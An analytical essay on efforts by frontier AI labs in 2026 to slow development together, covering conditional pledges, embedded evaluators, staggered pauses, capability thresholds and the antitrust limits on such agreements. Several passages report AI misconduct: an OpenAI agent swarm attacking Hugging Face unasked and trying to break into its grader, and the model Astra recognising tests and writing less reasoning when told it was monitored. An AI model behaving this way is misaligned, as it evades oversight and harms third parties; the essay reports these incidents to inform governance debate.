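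Anthropic's defenders can answer that the pledge gave rivals no reason to slow down if they doubted that Anthropic would really stop while they carried on. It would not have given them a reason even if they had believed it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm does better to race if its rival will pace regardless, unless the danger is very high. A promise to be careful can therefore encourage others to race if it is unconditional, but can restrain them if it depends on their conduct.

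That is a good argument for making the pledge conditional, but a weaker one for the conditions Anthropic chose. A company trying to influence its rivals would say what they had to do, how it would check, and how soon it would respond. Anthropic instead made its promise depend on its own belief about its lead. The defence also leaves out that the old pledge was mainly a restraint on Anthropic itself. It gave employees and the public a standard for judging the company, even if no rival took notice.

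Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company's policy no longer gives outsiders a test for when that point has come.

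## The 2026 calls to slow frontier development together

During 2026, several AI executives and many of their employees called for the leading labs to slow down together, which is the opposite of a competitor clause. The table lists the main offers and what each depended on. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with employee-like access to a lab. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a language model.

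| Date | Who | Contribution | Condition | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Slowing or pausing development | The other leading labs take part | A credible method, not specified |
| July | 1,171 employees of AI companies | None, but they ask for tools to slow the whole frontier | Support from the US government | Not applicable |
| August and September | OpenAI | Two pauses in training | None announced | OpenAI's own statements |
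| September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Admitting embedded evaluators | None | The evaluators' published findings |
| September | Anthropic | Limits on the pace of progress | Other labs agree and the government helps | Embedded evaluators |
| November 30 | Anthropic | A delay in pretraining and a 14-day wait before using new models to build the next | None that involves rivals | Anthropic's own statements |
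| November 30 | OpenAI | Limits on how capable AI becomes | Shared standards | Published scores on a common measure |

### A conditional offer and a petition

In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. It warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* quotes the company's view that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

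A pause would hold only if all the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they were doing so, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic mentioned agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics.

An offer like this requires nothing of a company until every rival has accepted. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* predicted in June that Anthropic would never have to keep its promise, because at least one rival would refuse. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier. The listing may explain the timing, but the bigger problem was that the offer depended on every lab agreeing, and there was no written agreement for them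 to sign.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

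The statement doesn't commit any company to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because it helps establish common knowledge that labs may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This could help a lot, because in the repeated six-lab game, a lab with a discount factor of 0.9 needs only about 10 percent confidence in the others before it joins in. Learning that rivals' senior scientists want the option of slowing down may be enough.

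Schulman also wanted labs to start designing these mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved. Two months later, Anthropic made a start.

### Why OpenAI matched the evaluators

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons why labs should slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second is that in July, during a test of hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

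He argued that the 2023 calls to slow down had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thought that with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, common limits among labs in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, access badges, company computers and direct access to employees. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Infobae adds that this lets others verify what Anthropic does but doesn't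 slow the company down.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman also announced that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators.

Admitting evaluators was easy for other labs to match because it cost little compared with a slowdown. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A lab can also admit evaluators without giving up its lead or negotiating with anyone. The labs wanted an antitrust waiver before discussing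 joint limits on speed, as Miller notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

OpenAI had its own reasons to admit outside evaluators. Its agents had caused the Hugging Face incident, and it needed to reassure customers and governments. It might have admitted them even if Anthropic had said nothing, so its decision is only weak evidence that one lab's example influences another.

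A slowdown is much harder to match. In the six-lab example, a lab that matches one rival's contribution gives up 1 and gets back 0.6 from the two units together, so it ends up 0.4 worse off than if neither had contributed, even if the rival would withdraw without a match. Matching leaves a lab better off only when at least four labs take part.

### How much the evaluators can see

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR, the non-profit he had named as an example, was already working inside the company before he made the offer. Tech Trenches dates METR's work there from August 12 to October 29. METR then estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It also estimated that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80 percent of the speed-up.

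The access had some value because rivals could hardly have measured this from outside. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other labs have to trust METR's judgement.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent but says the labs have not given evaluators full employee-like access. Even a well-meaning lab has intellectual property to protect, and access is expensive and annoying to arrange. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise, but it is less clear that either company has fully kept it.

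The American Conservative questions METR's independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a fair reason to want more than one evaluator, but they don't show that METR went easy on Anthropic. METR's review found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research, which Anthropic doubted at the time.

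Evaluators' findings also need to have consequences. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. A METR report can embarrass a lab or show its rivals that it has sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such early warning is enough to keep two firms pacing, but only if they have already agreed to pace and each is ready to respond.

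### The pauses came one after another

OpenAI was the first to slow down. Fortune reported in August that the company had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI had also found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and it stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests.

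The extra time did not settle whether Astra was safe. About half the time, the model could tell that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A pause of a few weeks can end on schedule before anyone knows whether the model is safe.

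In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do more safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause had presumably ended by late November, when Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned in *AI #196* that the company had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

By then Anthropic was pausing, having moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. So the two companies' pauses seem not to have overlapped, which makes them much less useful. Suppose three labs are level and two of them each stop for six weeks, one after the other. After 12 weeks, those two have each made six weeks of progress, but the third has made 12, so the frontier has not slowed.

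Google may have been the third lab. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Anthropic, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google claims that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

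Labs begin training a model long before they release it, so Google's releases don't prove that it ignored the call to slow down. Hassabis had said only that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined, and not all of them had. Anthropic kept releasing models too. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Labs can see their rivals' releases but not their delays, so even a lab that has slowed its training may look as if it is racing.

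Meta and xAI gave mixed signals. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement, but its chief executive, Zuckerberg, doubted that labs needed to coordinate. Musk endorsed the September essay, but his endorsement did not require xAI to give anything up.

### A delay and a waiting period

Amodei announced the delay on November 30, in the second part of his essay. It would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. He said no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted to better protect the new model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

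UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the time. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will offset part of the delay.

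He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay could use up nearly half its lead. Investors seemed unworried. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning, although some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day.

The second measure is a waiting period of 14 days between when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier and when it uses that model for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

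The waits would matter more if AI could build its successor very quickly. If that took one day, a 14-day wait would still allow about 24 generations of models a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. Frontier models now take months to build, and a lab can keep using its older models in the meantime, so a 14-day wait makes little difference. A lab could also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as advancing the frontier, unless someone else decides what counts.

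### An agreement or a law

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence and to raise the limits as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people can still monitor what the model does. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

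OpenAI complains that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. This is a basic problem for any withdrawal threat, because a lab can't make its restraint depend on conduct it can't see.

OpenAI proposes setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity falls as models get better. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, although rivals could learn something from it.

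Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Comparison is hard partly because labs divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 50 longer ones, their perplexities are 4 and 16. Labs could fix this by measuring perplexity per character on the same text. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, but an embedded evaluator could run the same hidden test at every lab.

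Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. He and OpenAI disagree more about who should decide. OpenAI proposes standards that developers agree on. It doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

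Amodei wants a law that would require developers to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally, and before selling it, and to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. The law would also require embedded evaluators and the longer waiting period. Under such a law, a lab that complied would not have to threaten its rivals, because the government would punish rivals that did not comply.

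### What Anthropic did with its threat

In June, Anthropic described a slowdown that depended on every leading lab taking part. In November, it slowed down without asking other labs for anything in return. The delay isn't binding, though, because, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough.

In the six-lab example, a lab that contributes regardless of what the others do gives each of them 0.3. This doesn't change their choice, because each still gains 0.7 by defaulting. Anthropic's delay has the same weakness. A rival that expects the delay to last until January no matter how other labs respond can use the time to catch up.

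Anthropic can still threaten its rivals, since it can resume pretraining whenever it likes. But it hasn't told them what they could do to make the delay longer or shorter. The delay is about the right length for the test that a leader can run at little loss to itself in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a rival can hardly respond well if it doesn't know what response Anthropic is waiting for.

OpenAI said it paused in September for safety and security work, and Amodei's stated reason for extending the delay is unsatisfactory progress. Neither reason concerns a rival's conduct. OpenAI still has its competitor clause, but Altman and Brockman did not invoke it in November.

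A lab could also resume because of a rival without saying so. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, other labs won't know whether it did so because it was satisfied with its security or because it was worried about Gemini. The pauses are therefore poor evidence about withdrawal threats.

Amodei says the measures demonstrate his belief in the law he proposes. Unilateral restraint may be better used to support such a law than to influence rivals directly. A company that asks Congress to limit the speed of development is more convincing if it has already accepted part of that limit. Amodei's earlier essay described regulation as the most effective method because it covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate. But Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion in computing power and has commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Rivals therefore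 have reason to expect that Anthropic would respond to a serious challenge to its lead.

### Checking a delay from outside

Tech Trenches objects to the delay mainly because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It also complains that nobody has promised to check the 14-day wait or publish a log of which projects used the new model. Amodei says only that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research.

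There is some outside evidence that the delay happened. On October 26, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives Anthropic a reason to be truthful that it wouldn't have in a blog post. For this reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But the prospectus can't show how much the delay slowed Anthropic, since that depends on what it would otherwise have done.

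A lab could make this easier to check by promising not to start any training run above a certain size before a certain date. An evaluator could then check compliance without knowing the lab's original plans.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* doubts that anyone could monitor a limit on self-improvement. Amodei compares his speed limit with the SALT treaties, which capped the number of nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The article also notes that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can even measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

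These objections are strongest against a treaty between governments that won't let inspectors in. American labs can admit inspectors, and two have promised to. With access to computing records, evaluators could see when a large training run starts and which model is working on it. Telling capability research from safety research would be harder, because much of the work serves both.

### Who would gain from a speed limit

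Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. He also observes that Amodei did not postpone Anthropic's stock market listing despite his concern. The listing went ahead in November and raised about $81 billion.

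The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel that would protect established companies from newcomers, who could not bear the same regulatory burden. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam makes a similar complaint and adds that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, does not discuss aligning the officials who could shut it down. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries tend to capture the agencies that regulate them.

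Amodei replies in part that his law would apply only to labs at or near the frontier. A small company far behind would not have to wait 60 to 90 days, so it could catch up while the leaders waited. But the law would apply to it once it neared the frontier, and a large incumbent could more easily pay for evaluators and testing. The rules could therefore still make it harder to become a leader.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress, and that leaked in October, is better evidence for the critics. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department go to court to stop a model. The danger also had to be imminent and threaten to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Anthropic soon said it would change that part, and in November Amodei argued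 that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. The published principles are stricter than the draft, but they have not been written into a bill and have no sponsor or committee.

Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Mowshowitz supports the direction of Amodei's principles but worries that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that reveals little. Mandatory audits would help only if the auditors could demand changes.

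### Whether Chinese labs would catch up

A common American rule would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that US frontier labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay could use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Longer waits could use up more, especially if a lab had to wait after each new model. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

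Amodei proposes slowing the Chinese labs down as well by restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there is room for more caution. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, since Amodei's other objections to a pause are unrelated to China.

Neither government welcomed the September proposal. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

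The New Indian Express says it is contradictory to ask the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a two-player model from KU Leuven and the non-profit Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, this ends when the laggard comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect.

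If the model is right, learning more about accidents such as the Hugging Face attack would make Chinese labs more likely to slow down. The September essay had three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing, by the newspaper's count. In November, Amodei praised the White House for agreeing with China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

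## Buist v. Anthropic and the limits antitrust law sets on agreements

"We stop if you stop" works as a threat only if rivals understand it, but US antitrust law may forbid competitors to reach an understanding about how fast they improve their products. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called on the leading labs to pace AI development, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI), accusing them of reaching such an understanding.

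### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times any loss they can prove.

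The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their objection that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

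The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of executives' public statements. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and same-day endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

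Amodei had written that some safety conversations between labs would need a government waiver. The plaintiffs argue that his statement shows the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and that going ahead anyway proves intent. If courts accept this argument, a lab that publicly asks whether a safety agreement is legal will create evidence against itself.

### Agreeing, or only watching each other

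Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that acts alone can't violate Section 1. Competitors can act alike without agreeing, because each may respond sensibly to what the others do. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who point to parallel conduct must also allege facts that make an agreement plausible.

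The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could therefore be acting lawfully. Each holds back because it expects the other to speed up otherwise, and neither has to promise anything. A court might see this as two companies making separate decisions, even though an economist would call it cooperation sustained by a threat.

A recent ruling in the same district court shows what kind of parallel conduct can support a conspiracy claim. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) describes a case in which customers accuse the three companies of conspiring to restrict the supply of DRAM, a common type of memory chip. The companies reply that each made its own rational choice. An appeals court had upheld the dismissal of similar claims against them in 2022. But on November 14, Judge Noël Wise compared the alleged conduct to "hawks flying in formation"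 and let the new case proceed, because the plaintiffs alleged more than rivals watching one another. They say the companies cut production at the same time, moved together into another kind of memory, and refused long-term contracts for the ordinary kind.

The memory-chip plaintiffs can point to coordinated conduct and to prices that rose 171.8 percent in a year, but not to a public agreement. The AI subscribers have public statements but much less coordinated conduct to cite, since OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have paused at different times in 2026 and Google kept releasing models.

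An offer can lead to antitrust enforcement even if nobody accepts it. In 2004, the head of Valassis, a company that printed newspaper coupon inserts, told investors that the company would end a price war if its only rival did the same, and would otherwise resume it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if the other leading labs verifiably did so. Its offer has the same structure, although Anthropic wanted more safety rather than higher prices.

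### How strong the case is

The subscribers' main difficulty is showing what the companies agreed to. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, common limits and global coordination, and an executive who endorsed the essay may have meant to endorse only some of these. Nobody named a speed, a date or a maximum size for training runs. OpenAI clearly matched only one step, admitting evaluators, which doesn't slow a lab down. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, so the subscribers can't rely on the parts of the essay that call for it.

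Proving a loss will be hard too. The plaintiffs sued less than a week after the alleged agreement, before it could have had much effect on any product. They would have to estimate how good Claude or Gemini would have become without the agreement, and how much of any delay came from decisions each company would have made anyway. OpenAI, for example, had strong reasons of its own to pause after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

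SpaceXAI has an additional defence, since Lehane mentioned only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as partners in the talks. It tried to split off from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge refused to let it split off. As far as is publicly known, the court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs' claims are strong enough to proceed.

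That decision matters even if the subscribers would lose at trial, because once a case proceeds, plaintiffs can usually demand emails, meeting notes and release plans. If the labs discussed what they would do to a member that stopped cooperating, records of that discussion would probably be the best evidence of an agreement.

### Why a good motive may not be a defence

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, per se (automatically, whatever the justification). Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to restrict output, because competitors promise to stop developing and releasing products.

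Unlike an ordinary output restriction, a pause would let the labs sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted, so a court would have to decide whether slower improvement counts as lower output. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the wording of a deal could matter a lot. A court would probably treat labs more favorably if they invest jointly in safety research and set their own timelines than if they agree to slow down together.

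Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and that an industry can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition is dangerous. Amodei's argument for pacing is close to the one the Court rejected.

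Labs would do better to argue that a safety agreement improves competition. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so a shared test could help them choose and make them more willing to buy. This argument is a plausible defence of common testing, but it is much weaker for a common delay, which gives buyers nothing to compare.

Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who bought nothing. But a lab's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, including suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy. A lab may therefore avoid an agreement that the courts would eventually have allowed.

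A joint withdrawal can itself be illegal. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients had agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held this boycott illegal per se, although the lawyers had argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence. If five labs agreed to stop doing business with a sixth because it had left a safety pact, the sixth lab could sue them over the boycott as well as the pact.

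### Joint research is safer than joint restraint

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. The act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the FTC and the Justice Department in time, they owe only actual damages instead of treble damages if they lose.

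Holland & Knight describes this protection as partial. The act generally excludes agreements that restrict what members sell or research outside the venture. Six labs could use the act to build a shared test for deception, but they couldn't rely on it if they promised to stop their own training runs. A 2004 amendment limits the damages that standards bodies can owe, but doesn't cover the companies that take part in them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would therefore not be covered as participants if they set up the standards body they have discussed.

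Partners in a research venture can normally refuse to share results with a company that stops contributing, so excluding that company is the easiest sanction to defend in court. Unfortunately, a threat to stop shared research is less credible than a threat to speed up development, which antitrust law treats most strictly.

### The carmakers that agreed to clean no better than required

Competition law can also punish companies for agreeing to contribute too little. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for an agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust. Volkswagen (including its Audi and Porsche brands), BMW and Daimler had technology that removed nitrogen oxides by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A car that carried more AdBlue could clean its exhaust more thoroughly. Between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and the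 distance a car should travel between refills, and assured one another that none would compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

The Commission raised no competition concerns about some of their cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the tanks and the joint development of dosing software. In a similar case in 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled.

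Frontier labs could do the same with a safety standard. If they agree on a set of tests and also understand that nobody will advertise doing more, the standard becomes a ceiling and removes the competitive pressure that Amodei relies on in his "Race to the Top". An antitrust authority that broke up this understanding would help safety.

A pacing agreement would have the opposite aim, since the labs would hold back capability and do more safety work. But a court might see both as competitors agreeing to limit technical progress, so good intentions may not be enough to distinguish them. Labs could make the difference clearer by setting only minimum standards that each member is free to exceed.

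The carmakers' case also shows how the law can give cartel members a reason to report each other. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had told the Commission about the cartel. A lab facing punishment under a secret pact could likewise threaten to report the others. Making the whole agreement public would weaken this threat, but it would also make it easier for anyone to sue.

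### Four ways to pause together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a fairly detailed plan for a joint slowdown. Under the plan, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. The developers then study the problem, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. During a pause, they also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research.

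Most of the time, then, the labs compete as usual. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But they don't settle what counts as failing a test or as a similar model, so a lab that wanted to continue development could dispute both.

They consider four versions of the plan. The table lists each version with Felstead's assessment of the antitrust risk and the sanction available under it against a lab that left or resumed early.

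| Version | What commits a lab to pause | Antitrust risk | Sanction for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low | Bad publicity, and each other lab may decide to resume |
| Collective agreement | A promise to the other labs | High | Contract penalties, if a court would enforce them |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests several labs | Intermediate | Loss of the auditor's warnings and approval |
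| Legal requirement | A law | Very low | Fines or court orders |

Under the voluntary version, a lab may lawfully respond to a rival by speeding up, as long as it decides alone, but the labs couldn't arrange in advance who would respond. In the six-lab example, the threat survives renegotiation only if exactly three of the five innocent labs withdraw and the other two carry on. They would be unlikely to arrive at that split without discussing it.

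A collective agreement can specify much stronger sanctions, such as deposits and penalties, but courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. If the agreement to pause broke antitrust law, a lab that defaulted could argue that it owed nothing, and the contract would be evidence of exactly what the labs had agreed.

The auditor version looks more promising. Each lab signs only with the auditor, and Alaga and Schuett suggest that using a third party could avoid some antitrust problems. Felstead agrees that this version is easier to defend, but points out that one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. A court could conclude that the separate contracts were a single agreement, especially if each lab signed because it knew the others would. An assurance clause, under which no contract binds until all six labs have signed, would come close to proving a single agreement.

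The labs could reduce that risk by letting the auditor stop only the lab whose model failed. The auditor would warn the others, and each would decide for itself whether to pause. The auditor could deny future warnings to a lab that broke its own contract, which would be a loss if the warnings were useful. But nothing would oblige the other labs to stop, so this lower-risk design gives up most of the coordination.

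Only a law could impose heavy sanctions with little antitrust risk, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass such a law.

### Do the labs need an exemption?

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and said the government wouldn't need to take part in them. Anthropic had already asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination antitrust law allows, in a 2024 submission that Felstead quotes in his earlier paper.

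Altman's reply addressed a narrower issue, though it sounds like a disagreement. He welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and said OpenAI didn't need an exemption to begin giving others confidence in its safety work. A lab can admit evaluators or report an accident without agreeing with anyone on how fast to develop AI. Neither Altman's statement nor Lehane's establishes that labs may jointly limit the speed of development.

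Current and former antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption. A legal briefing on Mondaq quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Former FTC chair Lina Khan said existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption.

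These officials have good reason to worry about a cartel, but their reassurance is mostly about sharing technical information. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing details of cyberattacks. The briefing warns that this statement doesn't settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which are closer to the decisions competitors are supposed to make separately.

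The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan. New guidance or a review would help labs that want to exchange warnings or run joint tests. Courts may find official guidance persuasive, but private plaintiffs can still sue, as the four subscribers did.

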